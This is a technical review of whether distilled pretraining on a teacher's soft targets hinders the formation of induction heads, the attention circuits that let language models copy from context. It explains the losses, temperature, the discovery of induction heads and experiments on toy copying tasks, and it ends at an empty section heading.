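# Induction heads and soft training targets: does learning from a teacher hinder copying in language models?

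## Next-token training, soft targets and copying from context

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In standard pretraining, the long first stage of training, the label at each position is the token that came next. Since 2024, several developers have trained smaller models to match the probabilities that a larger existing model assigns to every possible next token, either in addition to training on the standard labels or instead of it. Researchers call this technique knowledge distillation, the larger model the teacher, and the smaller model the student.

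A hard target is a label taken from the text that puts all the probability on one token, while a soft target comes from a teacher and spreads the probability over several tokens. Suppose a text contains the sentence "I work at Gym", and some pages later the same speaker, asked where they work, answers "I work at". The context determines that the next token is "Gym". A hard target gives "Gym" 100%, while a teacher might give it 90% and spread the other 10% over "hospital", "home" and other words. Does a student lose anything by learning from the teacher's label?

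Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) argued in *Distilled Pretraining*, the source of the Gym sentence, that soft targets impair induction heads, the components a model uses to copy from earlier text. That could mean that the heads form later, that they never form properly, or that the finished model scores worse on tasks that depend on the context. Each of these needs its own evidence, because the heads could form late and still work well by the end of training.

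### The loss with a hard target

A model has a fixed vocabulary of $k$ tokens, often a few hundred thousand. At every position it outputs one number per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training compares these probabilities with the target $y$ by means of the cross-entropy,

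$$\ell(y, p) = -\sum_j y_j \log p_j .$$

With a hard target, only one term remains, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "Gym" 50%, the loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms); at 90% it is 0.11, and at 100% it is zero. Training shifts the weights, the model's adjustable numbers, to lower the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_i - y_i$, the probability minus the target, so when a token's probability is too low, training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to the shortfall.

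The entropy of the target, $H(y) = -\sum_j y_j \log y_j$, measures how spread out the target distribution is. A hard target has entropy zero, and a target split equally among three tokens has entropy $\log 3$, about 1.10. $H(y)$ is also the lowest cross-entropy any prediction can achieve, and only $p = y$ achieves it.

### Soft targets, the mixed loss and temperature

Let $s$ be the teacher's distribution at a position. The loss that Goyal and colleagues use is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

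$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(y, p) + \alpha\,\ell(s, p)$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which is standard pretraining, to 1, where the student learns from the teacher alone. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the weighted sum of the two losses equals a single cross-entropy with the blended target $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha s$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the teacher gives 90% to "Gym", the true next token, the student's target for "Gym" is 95%.

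Many papers write the second term differently. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, for example, have the student minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For training purposes the two are the same thing, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, p) = \ell(s, p) - H(s),$$

and $H(s)$ depends only on the teacher, whose weights stay frozen. Subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. The KL divergence can fall to zero, while the cross-entropy bottoms out at $H(s)$, so the two loss curves sit at different heights.

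With $\alpha = 1$, these formulas give an upward push on the "Gym" logit of 0.99 for the hard target and 0.89 for the 90% soft target early in training, when the student gives "Gym" only 1%. The pushes fall to 0.5 and 0.4 when the student reaches 50%, and to 0.1 and 0 at 90%. A student that stops at 90% still produces "Gym" whenever it outputs its most probable token. At a single position, then, the handicap seems mild, at least until late in training. Only experiments can settle whether it stays mild when several components have to form together.

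A temperature, $T$, also controls how soft the teacher's labels are. It divides the teacher's logits before the softmax: $s = \mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}} / T)$. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. If the teacher has just two candidates, at 90% and 10%, then $T = 2$ turns them into 75% and 25%, and $T = 0.5$ into about 99% and 1%. The effect of flattening is much larger when the distribution has a long tail. If the teacher gives "Gym" 99% and divides the last 1% evenly among a thousand other tokens, $T = 2$ lowers the share of "Gym" to about 24%, because each of the other tokens gains a little and the gains add up. A temperature that seems harmless with two candidates can therefore ruin a label at the positions where copying matters.

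Conventions for applying the temperature also differ. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) describes the classical version, which goes back to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015. It divides the logits of both teacher and student by the same temperature and uses a factor of $T^2$ to compensate for the smaller gradients. A student that matches its teacher perfectly under this scheme learns the teacher's ordinary, unflattened predictions. In language-model pretraining, developers more often apply the temperature only to the teacher, so the student learns to output the flattened distribution. Lu and Liu avoid the issue by keeping $T = 1$.

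### Where a teacher adds information

Goyal and colleagues contrast two kinds of prompt. Many continuations are good after "I work at" when no earlier text narrows the choice. Suppose "hospital", "gym" and "restaurant" follow equally often. Each occurrence in the training data gives the student only one of them, so the student needs many occurrences to estimate their probabilities. After 100 occurrences, the estimate for each token is typically off by about five percentage points. A good teacher provides all three probabilities at the first occurrence. Only "5" is right after "2+3=", so one hard target already contains the whole answer, and a perfect teacher would produce the same label.

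Hard targets are noisy but unbiased, because over many occurrences they average out to the true distribution of the text. A teacher's soft targets are less noisy but include the teacher's errors. The reduction in noise usually outweighs these errors when many continuations are possible, but when only one is right, there is no noise to remove and the soft targets only add the teacher's errors.

Whether the next token is open or nearly certain depends on the earlier text. After "I work at", it is open in a fresh text but nearly certain in a text that has already named the Gym. A teacher that copies well will therefore give "Gym" close to 100% the second time, so the 90% in the opening example partly reflects how well the teacher itself copies. It may also reflect real uncertainty, because ordinary prose rarely determines a token completely. The speaker might continue with "the Gym" or "a gym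 near the station", and then 90% could be an accurate estimate. This makes the argument harder to test on real text than on artificial sequences, where the experimenter decides which tokens are certain.

### Attention and in-context learning

To copy "Gym", a model has to carry information from one place in the text to another. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. From the vector at the current position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i$, and from each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It scores every position by how well its key matches the query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

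$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The head then adds the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, after one more linear map, to the vector at position $i$. If almost all the weight falls on the earlier "Gym", the head in effect fetches that token, and the model can raise its logit. Transformers do this with a copying circuit of two cooperating heads, a previous-token head and, in a later layer, an induction head.

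Such heads form during training because the gradient at positions like the second "Gym" flows back from the logits, through the attention weights, to the parameters that produce the queries and keys. Soft targets can affect copying only by changing this gradient.

Copying from earlier text is a simple case of in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to predict better, without changing the model's weights. Its counterpart, which Goyal and colleagues call in-weights learning, stores knowledge in the weights during training. A model completes "The capital of France is" from its weights. But if the prompt contains a story in which the capital has moved to Lyon, the model must use the context to give the answer that fits the story. In one of Goyal and colleagues' tests, the passage similarly contradicts a known fact, so a model that relies on its weights answers incorrectly.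 In-context learning also includes tasks beyond copying, such as picking up a rule from a few worked examples. Those tasks may depend on other mechanisms, so harm to copying would not necessarily harm all in-context learning.

### Distilled pretraining in released models

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models on a teacher's distribution instead of the hard target, which amounts to $\alpha = 1$, and trained the 27-billion-parameter model without a teacher. The developers also compared the two methods on a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. It averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 60.3 without one. This large gain explains why developers adopted the method, but a benchmark average does not measure copying separately.

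Google extended distillation to every size of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says only that pretraining was similar to Gemma 3's and gives no details of a teacher or its targets. Gemma 4 was probably also trained on soft targets, though this is an inference. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters in total, learned during pretraining from Behemoth, a teacher with nearly two trillion parameters. The loss combined soft and hard targets and changed their relative weighting as training proceeded. Meta did not publish those weightings.

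Storing a few hundred thousand probabilities for each of trillions of tokens would be expensive for any of these developers, so they keep a small selection. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 256 tokens per position from a vocabulary of 262,000, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The developers then set all other probabilities to zero and rescale the sampled ones to sum to 1. This does fairly little harm to copying, because a token to which the teacher gives 90% is almost certain to be in the sample, and rescaling can only raise its share.

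Others keep only the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) trained students of 300 million parameters this way and found them strongly miscalibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often they were right. The mismatch was worse for smaller $K$. To avoid such problems, Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) splits the loss into two terms. One matches the total probability that the teacher gives to its top $K$ tokens, and the other matches the proportions among them. Temperature applies only to the second. Copying suffers more when the teacher's top $K$ leaves out the copied token altogether. Yuan and colleagues observed that small selections often omit the token that actually came next. The soft target for that token is then zero, and training with $\alpha = 1$ pushes the student away from the right answer.

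People often mention Gemma together with models that were pruned before distillation, but the pruned models bear less directly on the question. To make the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models in *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta first pruned Llama 3.1 8B, cutting parts out of the trained network, and then used the logits of the 8B and 70B models as targets to recover the lost performance. Mistral AI did much the same for the 14-, 8- and 3-billion-parameter models in *Ministral 3* (2026), which all derive from a 24-billion-parameter model. A pruned student starts with much of a trained model's weights, quite possibly including working copying circuits. Soft targets might weaken such circuits or slow their repair, but they cannot delay the first formation of circuits that already exist. They could cause that delay in distilled pretraining in the strict sense, which starts from random weights. The Gemma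 reports mention no pruning, so their students were presumably trained this way.

The best mixing weight seems to differ between the two situations as well. Mistral found that the teacher's targets alone beat any mixture it tried with the next-token loss. Nvidia also used them alone, at temperature 1, when it pruned a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion for *Nemotron-H* (2025). *SlimQwen* (2026) starts the teacher's weight at 1 and lowers it only to 0.75. Lu and Liu trained their students from scratch and found that a mixture generally worked better than the teacher's targets alone. For a student of 1.7 billion parameters, the best teacher weight $\alpha$ was usually 0.2 with the weakest teachers and between 0.6 and 0.8 with most of the strong ones.

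## How an induction head copies, and how it was found

In the sequence "A B C D A", each letter stands for a token, and the model has to predict the token after the second A. B followed the first A, so B is a good guess if the text repeats. The copying circuit makes this prediction in two steps.

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, works at every position at once. It puts nearly all its attention on the position just before the current one and adds information about the token there to the current position's vector. The vector at B then holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second A encodes "A", while its keys encode the token that came before each position. Only one position matches:

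| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Token before it, from the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | D |
| Match with the query "A" | no | yes | no | no | no |

The induction head therefore puts most of its attention on B, and its output raises B's logit. If the text continues with B, the same two heads raise the logit of C and then of D, so the circuit can reproduce a long passage token by token. This works for any tokens A and B, even if they never appeared side by side in the training data.

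In real text, matching a single token is not always enough. In the Gym example, the query at the end of the second "I work at" encodes "at", so a head that matches only that token would spread its attention over every word that followed an earlier "at". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) often found heads that match several preceding tokens. Such a head would pick out the "at" in "I work at".

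### Queries, keys and values in the circuit

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, first described induction heads and worked out the mechanism from a model's weights. A head's query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it moves. Let $x_j$ be the vector that represents the token at position $j$. Once the previous-token head has added its output, position $j$ holds

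$$x_j + P\,x_{j-1}, \qquad P = W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} .$$

When the induction head at position $i$ multiplies its query by the key at position $j$, one term of the product is

$$x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K P \; x_{j-1} ,$$

which compares the current token with the token before position $j$. For copying to work, this term has to be large when the two tokens are the same and small otherwise. The induction head's own $W_O W_V$ then has to turn $x_j$ into a higher logit for the token at $j$.

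In a longer text, the matching position needs a higher score to get most of the attention. Suppose it scores 5 and every other position scores 0. Among the five positions of "A B C D A", the match gets 97% of the attention. In a text of 512 tokens it gets only about 23%, because the small weights on the other 511 positions add up. Its score would have to be about 10 for it to get 98%.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement key composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In value composition, the earlier output instead enters the values, so the later head passes on what the earlier one has already moved. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers could move a token's content forward two places. In query composition, the earlier output enters the query. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2, a model OpenAI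 released in 2019, work this way. An earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query shifts that number forward by one to match position 2, where B is. This only works if the vectors contain position information, and they did not in the models Olsson and colleagues trained themselves.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the sequence "A B C D A", B followed the earlier A, so the right guess for the next token is B. In "C B A D A", D followed the earlier A, so the right guess is D. A one-layer transformer computes each key from only the token and its position. In both sequences, B is at position 2, D is at position 4, and the query comes from an A at position 5. Every head therefore divides its attention between B and D in the same ratio for both sequences, even though the right guess differs.

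One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues examined one in which 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that, based on the training data, could plausibly follow the current one, and raises their logits. This does not help with a new name or a random string. The head also makes characteristic mistakes because it calculates where to attend separately from what to output. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

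A large enough one-layer transformer can still solve the task for texts of limited length. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay constant, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

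In the proof, Alice holds $k$ arbitrary bits and Bob needs one of them, but Alice does not know which, so she has to send him all $k$. Her bits are placed in a sequence where a marker from Bob comes just before the bit he needs, and the sequence ends with the same marker. A transformer that solves the induction task outputs that bit. In a single layer, each head's output is a weighted average over positions, so Alice can summarize her positions in a few numbers and send them to Bob, who adds his own. If the transformer were small, those numbers would take up fewer than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

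### The discovery in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic credit their co-author Chris Olah with discovering induction heads. They studied toy transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In a two-layer model they found several second-layer heads that all drew on one previous-token head in the first layer.

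To check what these heads did, the researchers gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such a string, yet the heads still attended to the right positions. A second check used only the weights. A matrix that maps each token to itself tends to have positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, both the matrix that matches tokens and the one that copies them had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues.

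The team later found a bug in the software used to make its diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram still shows the strong link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So the copying circuit can have more than two parts, even in a toy model.

### Following the heads through training

Researchers cannot yet read the weights of large models with MLP layers in this way, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

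The prefix-matching score is measured on a string of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common tokens, repeated four times. It is the average share of attention that a head gives to the positions an induction head should attend to. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head raises the logit of the attended token rather than those of other tokens. Real heads fall on a continuum for both scores, though some form a distinct group.

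The team analyzed 34 models at successive points in their training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and only some had MLP layers. The team saved 200 snapshots of each small model over about 10 billion training tokens. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and had only 14 or 15 snapshots each.

The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that uses the context predicts the later token better, so its score is negative. Early in training, the gap between the two losses was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, as a geometric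 average.

Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, which Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. In the large models it came 1–2% of the way through training. The change also appears as a small bump in the training loss, a stretch where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. Most new abilities leave no visible trace in the loss because it averages over so many kinds of token. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

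The in-context learning score can show whether a model has gone through the phase change, but it is a poor guide to which of two models uses its context better. After the phase change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out because it starts from token 50.

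Copying can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions before and after the phase change on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. The circuit lowers the average loss only because text repeats itself often enough for the gains to outweigh such errors.

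Induction heads also form early in newer models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three open models with about a billion active parameters each, and found most of the eventual induction heads already in place 0.3–2% of the way through training. Measured in tokens, the onset can be later than in the 2022 models. It came at about 23 billion tokens for OLMo 1B, although the two studies use different thresholds. Xu also found that the early and final sets of induction heads overlapped by only about a third, since some strong early heads faded and others formed late. A comparison of training methods should therefore score every head at every checkpoint, because tracing a few heads back from the finished model could give the wrong date for the onset.

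### Causal and correlational evidence

Olsson and colleagues wanted to show more than that induction heads exist. Their hypothesis was that these heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They offered six lines of evidence and rated each one themselves. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads do *most* of the work:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
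|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| A changed architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |
| The same heads do more abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility only |
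| The known mechanism should help in general | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy |

The ratings are higher for the more modest claim that induction heads account for *some* in-context learning. For this claim, removing the heads also gives strong evidence in small models with MLPs, and the mechanism gives strong evidence in small models and medium evidence in large ones.

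The researchers removed a head by running the model once to record where every head attended, then running it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns frozen as recorded. They did this more than 50,000 times across heads and snapshots. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The test understates how much the circuit needs its first half, the previous-token heads, because the frozen patterns keep the induction heads attending to the right places even when a previous-token head is removed. The team did not run the test on the full-scale models. A model ten times as large needs about 21 times the computation.

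*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out a limit of such tests.

 Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model relies on it at that point, but, as the review argues, it cannot show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. For that, someone has to intervene on the formation itself. Olsson and colleagues did so by giving each head one extra trainable number, $\alpha$, that blends every key with the key before it:

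$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a single layer can match on "preceded by A" without a previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that limited access to the preceding token had held in-context learning back. It is weaker evidence about induction heads specifically, because blended keys would help any other mechanism that needs the preceding token.

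The most striking evidence for large models is a set of examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head with a high prefix-matching score also attends to the corresponding word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another was given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These heads do more than copy literally, but a few chosen examples cannot establish how much of in-context learning they account for.

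Olsson and colleagues give the main rival explanation. The phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, with induction heads as one of several results. The other combinations could matter more in large models. The constant score after the phase change does not settle this, because the mechanisms behind it could change while the total stays the same. Researchers have since run removal experiments on larger models.

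The evidence for the basic circuit is stronger. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing that head. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65%, and also matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

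### Why the circuit forms abruptly

An induction head needs the output of a previous-token head to find the right position, and the previous-token head is of little use until an induction head reads that output. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested how far this dependence explains the sudden change. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to find the right one in the context. It first learned to choose between the two labels, which gave 50% accuracy, and accuracy stayed at that level for a long time. Then it rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

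The researchers repeated the training with parts of the computation clamped, which means that they supplied the correct intermediate result from the first step on and let the model learn the rest. The course of the loss depended on how many parts remained:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Previous-token head, matching, copying | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
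| Previous-token head | Matching, copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head, matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head, matching | Copying | smooth decline |
| Previous-token head, copying | Matching | nearly smooth decline |

Matching here means comparing the query with the keys, and copying means carrying the attended label through to the output. Each part improves smoothly when the others are in place, but the plateau and sudden drop appear when at least two have to develop together. Earlier work focused on the first two parts and mostly treated copying as easy.

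Singh and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model in which three quantities have to reach a target product. In its simplest form, with single numbers and a target of 1, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc) .$$

Each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ barely moves while the other two are tiny. If all three start at 0.01, their product takes about 100 units of time to reach half its target. It takes about 5 if one of them starts at 1, and less than 1 if two do. The jump comes from the same growth that was under way all along, which was at first too slow to affect the loss.

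Other studies support this picture. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies a two-layer transformer until 19 numbers describe its training. Only three grew large, corresponding to attending to the previous item, matching, and output. Under the paper's assumptions, these three always emerge in the same order, and the total time they take grows with the square of the context length. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that, in a small language model, key composition between the two kinds of head grew gradually from about step 2,000, while most of the rise in the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores came after step 8,500. The training data need not change at the jump either, since *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly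 over training.

Singh and colleagues also found that several heads became induction heads and were largely redundant. Removing any one of them except the strongest had almost no effect. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others together compensated for its loss. When the researchers allowed only one second-layer head throughout training, the model still learned the task, but later. Damage to a single head may therefore barely change a finished model's accuracy, even if it delayed the circuit's formation.

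The toy model also gives a first estimate of the effect of a softer target. Lowering the target product from 1 to 0.9 weakens the early push on all three numbers by a tenth and lengthens the wait from about 100 to about 111 units of time. The softer target therefore delays learning in proportion to the weaker push, but does not appear to prevent it. In actual training, the delay could be smaller because common optimizers rescale small gradients, or larger because a teacher that does not yet have enough context to copy may give the right token far less than 90% probability.

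## Small tasks that show when copying circuits form

Researchers have used artificial sequences and deliberately altered text to find out when copying circuits form early, late or not at all. None of these experiments uses a teacher, but several make the next token uncertain, and a soft target expresses the same kind of uncertainty.

### The trigger-token task

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, generated sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. They drew most characters from a fixed table, based on a small sample of Shakespeare, that gives the probability of each possible next character after every character. The table doesn't apply after a few characters, called triggers. Within one sequence, the same character, called the output, always follows a given trigger. The researchers drew a new output for each trigger in every sequence, usually with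 all 65 characters equally likely. If "a" is a trigger, "b" might follow every "a" in one sequence and "s" every "a" in the next.

A model can store the table in its weights because the table never changes, but it can find a trigger's output only in the sequence itself. It therefore cannot predict the output until the trigger has occurred once, after which the output is certain. Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy on outputs from the second occurrence onward for this reason. They generated fresh sequences for every training step so that the model could not memorize them.

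In one version of the task, the triggers are the same characters in every sequence. In another, the researchers draw new triggers for each sequence. With three triggers, a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer got over 99% of the outputs right with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer model reached only about 55%. It probably managed that much because a trigger's output occurs unusually often in its sequence, which a single layer can detect without tracking which character came before the output.

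The two versions also produced different induction heads. With fixed triggers, the head responded only to those triggers. With random triggers, it responded to every repeated character, so the rest of the model had to select between the copied character and the table's prediction. The model often predicted the copied character, unless that character was already one of the table's top predictions.

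### Which parts form first

The models learned the table first. Their loss on ordinary characters fell early in training, while they took longer to predict the trigger outputs well. To see the order in which the parts of the copying circuit form, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model so that a single matrix did each job. One matrix makes the first head attend to the previous position, another matches the current character with earlier ones, and an output matrix raises the attended character's logit. The researchers then trained on trigger outputs alone and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations. Training the two attention matrices didn't help until the output matrix had learned its part. The output matrix could learn by itself, but accuracy stayed poor until the attention matrices had learned too.

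This order makes sense because an untrained head attends to all positions about equally, so its output is an average over the whole sequence. That average always includes the correct character, while any other character is there only by chance. This slight excess is enough for the output matrix to learn to raise the logit of whatever the head attends to. Attending to the right position lowers the loss only after the output matrix has begun to do this, so the attention matrices learn later.

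The same reasoning explains the quadratic formation time that Muşat and colleagues derived. Their sequences contain $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model has to give its label. In an untrained head's average, the right label has a share of roughly $1/(2N)$. The gradient for the output part is therefore proportional to $1/N$, and this part forms in time proportional to $N$. Matching forms next. It needs the first layer to copy information about each item to the position of the label after it, but the first layer is still averaging too, so the signal is weaker by another factor of $N$. Matching therefore takes time proportional to $N^2$. Once it works, the previous-token part gets a strong gradient and forms quickly, so the time for the whole circuit also grows as $N^2$.

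The proof makes the strong assumptions that all weights start at zero, that the vectors for items, labels and positions are all at right angles to each other, that every training step uses the entire data distribution, and that the model always has to label the last item in the list. Simulations followed the quadratic curve. The order of the three parts is better established than the exact power, because two groups found the same order using different tasks and simplifications.

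The data also affects how quickly a model learns to copy. In the trigger-token task, learning took longer when the triggers were few, rare, or random rather than fixed. Bietti and colleagues think that few or rare triggers slow learning in the output matrix because they give it fewer outputs to learn from. Random triggers seem to slow learning in the attention matrices, which have to match many more characters.

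### Copying when the next token is uncertain

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which every token is uncertain, not just a trigger's first output as in the trigger-token task. Each sequence has its own random table of next-token probabilities, which the model never sees and has to estimate from the sequence so far. Most experiments used only two or three symbols and sequences of 100 tokens.

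The best estimate comes from counting pairs. Suppose symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before, and symbol $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times. With $k$ symbols, and with all tables equally likely beforehand, the probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k} .$$

If 1, 2 and 3 have followed the current symbol six times, three times and once, the best prediction is 54%, 31% and 15%.

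Two-layer attention-only transformers learned in three stages to make nearly optimal predictions. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they predicted each symbol according to how often it had occurred in the sequence, regardless of the current symbol. They stayed near that solution for a long time before switching rapidly to counting pairs. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, though not at exactly the same time. One-layer models never did much better than counting single symbols, even with eight times as much training.

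By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer spread its attention over all the positions that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Averaging the tokens at those positions gives the proportion of times each token followed the current one. Edelman and colleagues call these heads statistical induction heads. The circuit is the same as in "A B C D A", except that the current token has several earlier successors and the head outputs their mixture.

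The circuit forms here even though the next token is uncertain, even to someone who knows the table. With three symbols, the most likely next symbol has an average probability of 61%, and the average entropy is 0.83 nats. With two symbols, the figures are 75% and 0.5 nats. For comparison, a target that gives "Gym" 90% and one other word 10% has an entropy of 0.33 nats. An uncertain target therefore doesn't by itself prevent a copying circuit from forming.

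These models were trained on hard targets, but the result should also hold for accurate soft targets, because hard targets average out to the true distribution. A teacher with access to each sequence's table would move the student in the same direction on average, with less noise. But a real teacher's probabilities can be wrong, and those errors might hinder the copying circuit even though uncertainty in the targets does not.

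The intermediate solution was probably part of what held these models back. Using sequences of two symbols, Edelman and colleagues varied how much single-symbol counts helped predict the next symbol. When the counts didn't help, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The comparison is imperfect because tables with uninformative counts also differ from the original ones in other ways. But it fits a related result for sequences in which the next token depends on the previous two, where models passed through four stages: uniform guesses, single tokens, pairs and triples. Anything that strengthens the reward for a partial solution could delay the full one. A teacher that hasn't learned to use the context well might do this, since its targets reward the partial solution.

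### What a trained head computes

Exact counts become unreliable when matches are rare. With five symbols and a next token that depends on the previous two, there are 25 possible contexts, and each occurs only two or three times in 64 tokens. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that a two-layer transformer can combine exact matches with partial ones. In their construction, the weight that the induction head gives to position $s$ is

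$$w_s \propto e^{\beta_1 m_1 + \beta_2 m_2} .$$

Here $m_1$ is 1 if the token just before position $s$ matches the current token, and $m_2$ is 1 if the token two places before $s$ matches the token just before the current one. Each is 0 otherwise. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how much each match counts.

A sequence of 64 random tokens contains about 2.5 positions where both tokens match, 20 where one does and 40 where neither does. If both $\beta$s are 5, the head puts 95% of its attention on the full matches and copies almost strictly. If both are 2, the full matches get about 42%, the partial matches 46% and the rest 12%. The head then falls back on shorter contexts when it has little evidence for the longer one. Classical language models, built from tables of counts, used similar formulas for the same reason.

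A special token at the start of each sequence offers another way to make predictions less confident. If the head always gives this token some attention, it effectively adds a constant to every count, much like the 1 in the formula for counting pairs.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained simplified and standard two-layer transformers and found that the models had learned these attention patterns. In a task where contexts with the same last token tend to have similar successors, the models gave that last token more weight ($\beta_1 > \beta_2$). They also predicted better than any method that adds a fixed constant to the counts.

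An induction head can learn how sharply to copy. If a student's copying head spreads its attention more widely than the copying head of a model trained on hard targets, the student's head may be fitting its targets well. That would still be a drawback if the targets make the text seem less predictable than it is.

### Noise after the trigger

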